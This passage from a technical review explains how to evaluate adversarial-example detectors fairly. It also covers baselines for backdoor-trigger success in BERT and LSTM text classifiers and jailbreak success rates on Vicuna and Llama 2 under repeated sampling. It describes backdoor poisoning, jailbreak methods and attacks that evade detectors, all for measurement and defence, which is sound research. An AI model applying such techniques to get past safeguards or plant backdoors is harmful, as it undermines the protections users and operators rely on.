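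The images used to set the threshold must also be new to the detector. Yun and colleagues used 40,000 images to train their detector's parts, another 5,000 to put its two scores on a common scale, and separate images to set the threshold. A detector usually gives its training images lower suspicion scores than new ones, so a threshold set on them would be too low, and the detector would reject too many new clean images.

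A larger calibration sample does not keep the false positive rate at its nominal value if the clean images change after calibration. Random noise of up to 32/255 that did not change the predicted label raised a nominal 5% false positive rate to 17.51% and a nominal 1% rate to 12.38%. In five tests with other alterations, setting a new threshold on images from the changed source brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%. When the new images look more suspicious to the detector, as these noisy ones do, the new threshold is higher and the detector misses more attacks. A detection rate measured at 5% false positives on unaltered test images can therefore overstate the detection rate at the same false positive rate in use.

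Which threshold is best depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of inputs are attacked, the share that the system handles acceptably is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

where clean accuracy requires both a correct label and acceptance by the detector. Yun and colleagues give these figures for a one-step attack at 8/255 that ignores the detector:

| False positive rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
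|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% |

Of these three settings, 1% is best when fewer than about 14% of inputs are attacks, 5% is best up to about 41%, and 10% is best beyond that. The usual 5% would therefore suit a system under fairly heavy attack. This calculation treats rejecting a clean image and accepting a wrong answer as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is worse, the system would need a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

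### Success without an attack

In the example of a thousand images, the system would make some errors even without an attack. The classifier mislabels 60 of the original images and the detector accepts 57 of those, which gives a joint success rate of 5.7%. The attack raises this rate to 61.7%, an increase of 56.0 percentage points.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that the baseline can be far higher than 5.7% for text classifiers. A backdoor attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model outputs a label of the attacker's choice when the input has a chosen feature, called the trigger. The usual success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get this label. Some triggers are inserted words, which are easy to notice. Others, such as a particular sentence structure or the style of poetry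 or the Bible, are less conspicuous, and the attacker adds them by rewriting the whole sentence.

Shen and colleagues gave the rewritten sentences to models trained on clean data, which had no backdoor. Many of these models output the attacker's label anyway:

| Trigger | Task and model | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic style | Hate speech, BERT | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |
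| Poetic style | Film reviews, BERT | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews, LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% | 45.49 points |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews, BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts, BERT | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 points |
| Inserted words | Film reviews, BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

Tampering added only 1.49 points to the success rate of the poetic-style backdoor for hate speech, because the rewriting alone already produced the attacker's label on most sentences. The usual rate includes those sentences, which makes the backdoor look powerful. Shen and colleagues give two reasons why rewriting alone had this effect. Some rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, including 21.1% of one set of film reviews in poetic style. In other cases, rewriting changed the sentence's true label,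 so the attacker's label was now correct.

Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the backdoored and clean models' attack success rates. This isolates the effect of the backdoor, but a high rate on the clean model limits how large the difference can be. On hate speech, the backdoor added 1.49 points of a possible 11.45, or about 13%. For the sentence-structure trigger on the LSTM, an older kind of text network, it added 45.49 of a possible 52.41 points, or about 87%. Rewritten sentences can still be harmful when the difference is small. If rewriting fools a clean model on 80% of inputs and preserves their true labels, it is a strong ordinary attack that doesn't need a backdoor. As Shen and colleagues say, such an attack should be compared with other ordinary attacks.

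Jailbreak success rates also need a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 harmful requests to each model without any jailbreak, asking for one reply per request. On the model Vicuna, the Qwen3 evaluator counted 24% of these plain requests as successes. Three of the eight jailbreak methods scored 32% or 34% on Vicuna, only eight to ten points more. Translating the requests into rarely used languages lowered the rate to 6%.

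### Repeated attempts

Many jailbreak studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. When every attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, although the attack itself is no better.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so repetition usually helps less than the formula predicts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that wraps the request in a fictional scenario on Vicuna. Raising the number of replies per request from one to five increased the success rate from 32% to 66%. It would have reached 85% if every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt. Some requests succeed on almost any attempt and others almost never, so repetition helps little with either.

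The same test also reversed the ranking of two methods. Under the original settings, the fictional scenario scored 32% and a method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, but the rewriting method could collect up to 25 replies for each request, from five separate searches. When both methods could use at most five replies, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%. The number of replies does not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting method also ran one search instead of five, which gave it fewer starting points.

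A success rate over repeated attempts needs a baseline in which the unaltered request is also repeated. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 once each, none succeeded under any of their three tests. They then sent each request 100 times at the software's default level of randomness. The Qwen3 evaluator counted 50% of requests as successes, as mentioned earlier, and the trained classifier counted 80%. In the main comparison, where each of the eight jailbreaks could collect at most 25 replies, none had scored above 30% on Llama 2 by the Qwen3 evaluator, so sending the unaltered request 100 times outscored them all.

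Part of the 50% may come from evaluator error, because a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks would make at least one such mistake in 100 replies for about 63% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unaltered requests both with a single reply and with as many replies as the attack gets. They also suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which would distinguish a model that rarely fails on any one attempt from a model that resists repeated attempts.

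For a system with a detector, the value of repetition depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the operator blocks a user at the first rejected image. Each attempt then ends in an accepted wrong answer, with probability j, in a rejection, with probability r, or in an accepted right answer, after which the attacker tries another image. If attempts are independent, the chance of success before being blocked is

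j / (j + r)

In the earlier example of three attacks, attack A had a joint success rate of 10% and the detector rejected 5% of its images, while attack B had a joint success rate of 6% and the detector rejected 94%. Their joint rates differ by four points, but attack A succeeds before the block about 67% of the time and attack B only 6% of the time. Most of attack A's images are accepted but correctly labelled. These are not successes, but the attacker can try again after each one. If the operator never blocks anyone, both attacks eventually succeed.

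## Checking that an evaluation of a detector can be trusted

A low joint success rate can result from a strong detector or a weak attack. For years, researchers usually found out which only when somebody built a better attack.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They searched for the smallest change to an image, in L2 distance, that would give it a chosen wrong label. They could therefore report both whether the attack worked and how much larger the change had to be with a detector in place.

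| What the detector uses | Attack that ignored the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for attacked images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
| A second network that examines the image | 98% accurate on MNIST | Always succeeded, with changes 13% larger |
| A second network that examines inner layers | Caught 81%, with 28% false positives, on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
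| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, found nothing on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded by leaving the later components alone |
| A classifier that sees only the main components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62%, with 37% false positives, on MNIST | Not needed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
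| How typical the last layer's features are | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement when parts of the network randomly switch off | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time, with larger changes |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded with no larger changes |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who made no attempt to evade detection. Attackers also gained little from access to the trained detector. An attacker who trained a copy of the detector with an extra class on separate data, then attacked the copy, fooled the real system 98% of the time.

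The principal-components detector worked on MNIST because the images happen to have borders that are almost always black, and ordinary attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can leave the borders unchanged. The detector also can't use this signal on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders.

The detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, best shows why one adaptive attack may not be enough to test a detector. Carlini and Wagner first merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra "attacked" class, an approach that had worked against other detectors. Although this attack took full account of the defence, the detector still caught 60% of its images, and would have looked fairly good if the evaluation had stopped there. The uncertainty score varied so widely that no single weight balanced the attack's aims.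 Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and searched for an image that fooled them all, which succeeded 98% of the time.

### The noise test of Roth and colleagues

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that compares an image with noisy copies of itself. Let m(x) be the predicted class's lead over some other class, meaning the difference between their raw scores. Apart from some rescaling, the detector computes

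m(x) − average of m(x + noise)

and rejects the image if this drop is too large for any other class.

Suppose the detector rejects an image if noise reduces its lead by more than 3. A clean image's lead might fall from 8 to 7. PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, so the lead of its image might fall from 40 to 25. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary produces a fragile image, whose lead might fall from 0.5 to −5. The detector rejects both attacked images, but it would accept one whose lead fell from 8 to 7.

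The detector reportedly caught 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack designed to fool the classifier on noisy copies, with little success. When Hosseini and colleagues ran a version of that attack, the test still caught between 49% and 88% of its images at a 5% false positive rate, depending on the noise level. The attack made the wrong label survive noise but did not try to keep that label's lead over the others at an ordinary size.

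*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined a version of the detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. Its attack copied the class scores of a randomly chosen clean image from another class. Every attacked image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them using one source of noise and 10% using ten. When the attack also matched those scores on noisy copies, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged clean images. Hosseini and colleagues independently broke the detector using the similar attack described earlier.

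### Planting an example for the attack to find

In both cases, it took a better attack to show that the earlier one had been weak. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to test an attack directly, by running it on a modified system where a successful answer certainly exists. They call it the binarization test, because the modified classifier has only two classes. For a defence with a detector, it works as follows:

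1. Take a clean image and make many copies with random changes well inside the budget ε. These are the inner images.
2. Make one or more copies with random changes of exactly ε, redrawing each until the detector accepts it. These are the planted images.
3. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last. Train a new last layer that outputs class 0 for the inner images and class 1 for the planted ones. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this clean image.
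4. Run the original attack from the clean image, which is now in class 0. It succeeds if it finds an image within the budget that is in class 1 and that the detector accepts.
5. Repeat for many clean images. The score is the share on which the attack succeeds.

Every planted image is a valid adversarial example, so any failure to find one is due to the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also check that the test is not too easy by trying random changes, with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

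An attack that ignores the detector could pass this regular test. The defender tuned the detector for the original classification task, so it may hardly ever reject anything in the new two-class task. The inverted test fixes this by planting images that the detector rejects and reversing its decision, so the attack must find an image that is in class 1 and that the detector rejects.

An attack has to take the detector into account to pass both tests. Suppose an attack ignores the detector and always reaches class 1, and the detector rejects a share r of its images. The attack scores 1 − r on the regular test and r on the inverted one. These scores add up to 1, so they can't both reach 0.95. This calculation is approximate because the real tests use different planted images and last layers, so the sum may not be exactly 1.

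Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to thirteen published defences, three of which had detectors. Eleven of the original evaluations failed, including all three for detectors: the noise test, the honeypot defence and a detector by Yang and colleagues that examines the classifier's inner layers. Nobody had independently re-evaluated Yang and colleagues' detector. The original attack on it targeted only the classifier, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues built a new attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the inner features of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and cut the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

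The test caught eleven of the thirteen evaluations, all of which were misleading. This does not measure how common bad evaluations are, because all thirteen were of defences that researchers had already broken or later broke. One of the two it missed was the evaluation of Sen and colleagues' defence, where the attack worked but was given the wrong reference labels. In the other, the test was too easy, as random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

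The test also needs adapting when the classifier does not end in a simple linear layer, and some designs may make that impossible. A perfect score shows only that the attack can find examples planted in the modified system, and the original classifier may be harder to search.

An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences also scored below 0.95, including the one Bryniarski and colleagues used on the honeypots. An attack that breaks a defence needs no further proof of strength. The score matters when an attack fails to break a defence and the evaluator wants to treat that failure as evidence of security.

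### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr offers a check that does not require running an attack. He proved that a system with a robust detector at budget ε can be turned into a detector-free classifier that is robust at ε/2.

The proof uses the strict definition of robustness with detection given earlier, under which the system labels a clean image x correctly as y and either rejects each altered version within ε or labels it y. Now build a new classifier that handles any input z in this way:

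1. Run the original system on z. If it accepts z, output its label.
2. If it rejects z, search every input within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed x into z by at most ε/2. If the system accepts z, the label must be y, because z is within ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search covers only inputs within ε/2 of z. Each of them is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so any that the system accepts must also have the label y. The search is sure to find one, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z. The new classifier therefore outputs y in both cases.

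This holds for each image on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the original system's at ε. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

Nobody could run this classifier on real images because it would have to search too many possibilities. With ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255, so each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can take up to nine settings, giving as many as 10^2931 images. The proof is still useful because the new classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing power, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. This is plausible but unproven. If it is true, an impractical classifier far better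 than any known one would be nearly as surprising as a practical one.

Tramèr converted the published results of fourteen detectors into robust accuracies with detection. He then compared each with the best classifier he knew of at half the budget. Twelve of the fourteen implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. The table shows six of his comparisons, including both detectors that did not:

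| Dataset and detector's budget | Detector's implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | At least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 (Roth and colleagues) | At least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | At least 30% | 55% |

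Most of these detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. One team used an adaptive attack and reported catching at least 95% of attacks on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace the original with a clean digit from another class.

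Proven guarantees closely match the factor of two. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a system with a detector has 37% at 8/255. At double those budgets, 8/255 and 16/255, the figures are 33% and 32%.

The check can miss an ineffective detector, as it did with the noise test of Roth and colleagues. The test's implied accuracy of 66% was below the 79% of the best classifier at half the budget, so the comparison gave no reason for suspicion. An adaptive attack later reduced the test's detection rate to zero.

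### Checking a 93% result from 2026

Yun and colleagues report their most favourable adaptive result for their detector combined with an adversarially trained classifier. The system's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 93.32% to 93.57% at a 5% false positive rate. This seems to imply a classifier with about 93% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would be remarkable.

However, the 93% counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and it does not penalise the system for rejecting clean images. If the classifier's clean accuracy is a, then a × 93.32% of all images start with a correct label and stay safe under the attack. The detector rejects about 5% of clean images, which can remove up to five more points. Robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition is therefore between

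0.9332a − 0.05 and 0.9332a.

Yun and colleagues do not give a clean accuracy with this result. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in *VanillaBench* (2026) have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%. A clean accuracy of 82% gives a converted figure of 71.5% to 76.5%, and 94% gives 82.7% to 87.7%. The lower end, or even something below it, seems more likely because the classifier was a ResNet-110, a small network with 1.7 million parameters.

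The figure for comparison is the best classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr's figure of 79% dates from 2021, and benchmarks usually test at 8/255. At that budget, the best model that *Auto-ART* (2026) tested has a robust accuracy of 70.69%, and the network of Bartoldson and colleagues described earlier has 73.71%. A network's robust accuracy at 4/255 is at least as high as at 8/255, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

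In a June 2021 ranking that Lorenz and colleagues reproduce, the best classifiers trained without extra data had about 88.5% clean accuracy and 64.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr's 79% at 4/255 is for a classifier from the same work, so halving the attack budget recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to the attack. If the same holds for a network with about 94% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, its robust accuracy at 4/255 would be roughly 86%.

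After these corrections, the 93% result no longer implies an extraordinary classifier. Most of the converted range is below 86%, and its top is less than two points above that. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at 4/255 can be turned into an equally impractical detector robust at 8/255. A converted figure in the low 80s is therefore about what known classifiers could already provide in principle.

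The result could still be wrong, because the attack may have been weak. Suppose an attack on this classifier alone would make it mislabel 30% of the images it had first labelled correctly. For the joint success rate to stay below 7%, the detector would have to stop more than three quarters of those wrong labels. With an ordinary classifier, the detector stopped less than a quarter. Running both binarization tests and reporting misclassification and detection rates separately would help explain the difference.

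### Whether standard attack suites suit detectors

Many evaluations use AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses it with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) argues that this setting is unrealistically strong, because a simple detector that examines an image's frequencies catches almost all of AutoAttack's images, so few of these attacks would succeed in practice. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, search for the smallest change that alters the label and are much harder to detect.

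These are the shares of images that both fooled an undefended classifier and escaped the detector:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 41.3% |

The results support part of the argument. On CIFAR-10, this detector looks nearly perfect if tested only with AutoAttack, but it does little better than chance against two other well-known attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. It caught 47% of the attacked images in the DeepFool test and 57% in the Carlini-Wagner test. If half the test images were clean, the published F1 scores imply that it also rejected about 42% and 56% of the clean images in those tests.

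AutoAttack performs poorly partly because of the order in which it runs its attacks. In its standard mode, it passes an image to the next attack only if the previous one failed. The first attack, a version of PGD, fools an undefended classifier on nearly every image, so the other three contribute little. In their earlier study, Lorenz and colleagues also ran all four attacks separately on CIFAR-10. Their image-based detector had F1 scores of 94% and 91% against the two PGD versions, but only 60% and 64% against the other two, which the standard mode rarely reaches. Both of these lower scores are below the 67% that a detector would get by flagging every image if half were clean.

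The claim that AutoAttack is too strong is less convincing. None of the attacks in these experiments took the detector into account, and the researchers had trained the detector on examples of each attack. The low success rates show that PGD leaves traces when it isn't designed to avoid them, but not that every attack with a budget of 8/255 must leave them. Taking the detector into account can make a large difference. At a 5% false positive rate, Yun and colleagues' detector, paired with an ordinary classifier, had a system robust accuracy of 88.86% under AutoAttack, compared with 21% to 23% under the weighted-sum attack described earlier, though the two tests may not count exactly the same images.

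AutoAttack was built to test whether changes to an input within a given budget can make a classifier mislabel it, regardless of whether a detector would notice. It is a reasonable first test for a system with a detector, because a detector that fails needs no further study. But it covers only attackers who don't know the detector exists. An operator who expects attackers to use only off-the-shelf software might accept that limit, but should test several attacks separately, including those that change the input least.

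### A protocol for evaluating a detector

The following order settles the success condition before anyone sees a result.

1. **State the attacker's goal.** Say whether the attacker wants any wrong answer, a particular one, a rejected clean input or something else. Say what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. Attempts matter even without an attack if the system is random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes one that mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit the same digit until it failed.

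2. **State what the attack must preserve.** For images, this means a distance and a budget small enough to keep the true label, with people checking a sample of the successful attacks. For text or software, it means a test of meaning or function.

3. **Fix the threshold.** Choose it using clean inputs that played no part in training the detector, and measure the false positive rate on a further set. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the whole ROC curve. The threshold must not change after the attacks begin.

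4. **Attack the whole system.** Start with standard attacks that ignore the detector, then design attacks for its actual score. Try several objectives and weights, and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If the adaptive attack does worse than the standard ones, something is wrong with it.

5. **Test the attack.** Run the regular and inverted binarization tests with the same settings as in the evaluation, and report the success of random search beside them. If the attack fails, improve it and repeat the previous step.

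6. **Report all four outcomes.** Count the attacked inputs by whether the classifier mislabelled them and whether the detector rejected them. Do this for each attack and threshold, and do the same for the clean originals.

Suppose an attack on 1,000 images gives these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 320 | 80 |
| Wrong label | 180 | 420 |

The misclassification rate is 60%, the evasion rate is 50% and the joint success rate is 18%. The detector caught 70% of the wrong labels and withheld 80 correct answers. If the paper had reported only the first two rates, readers could have worked out only that the joint success rate was between 10% and 50%. Publishing the outcome for each image before and after the attack would also let readers calculate robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition and compare it with the best classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget.
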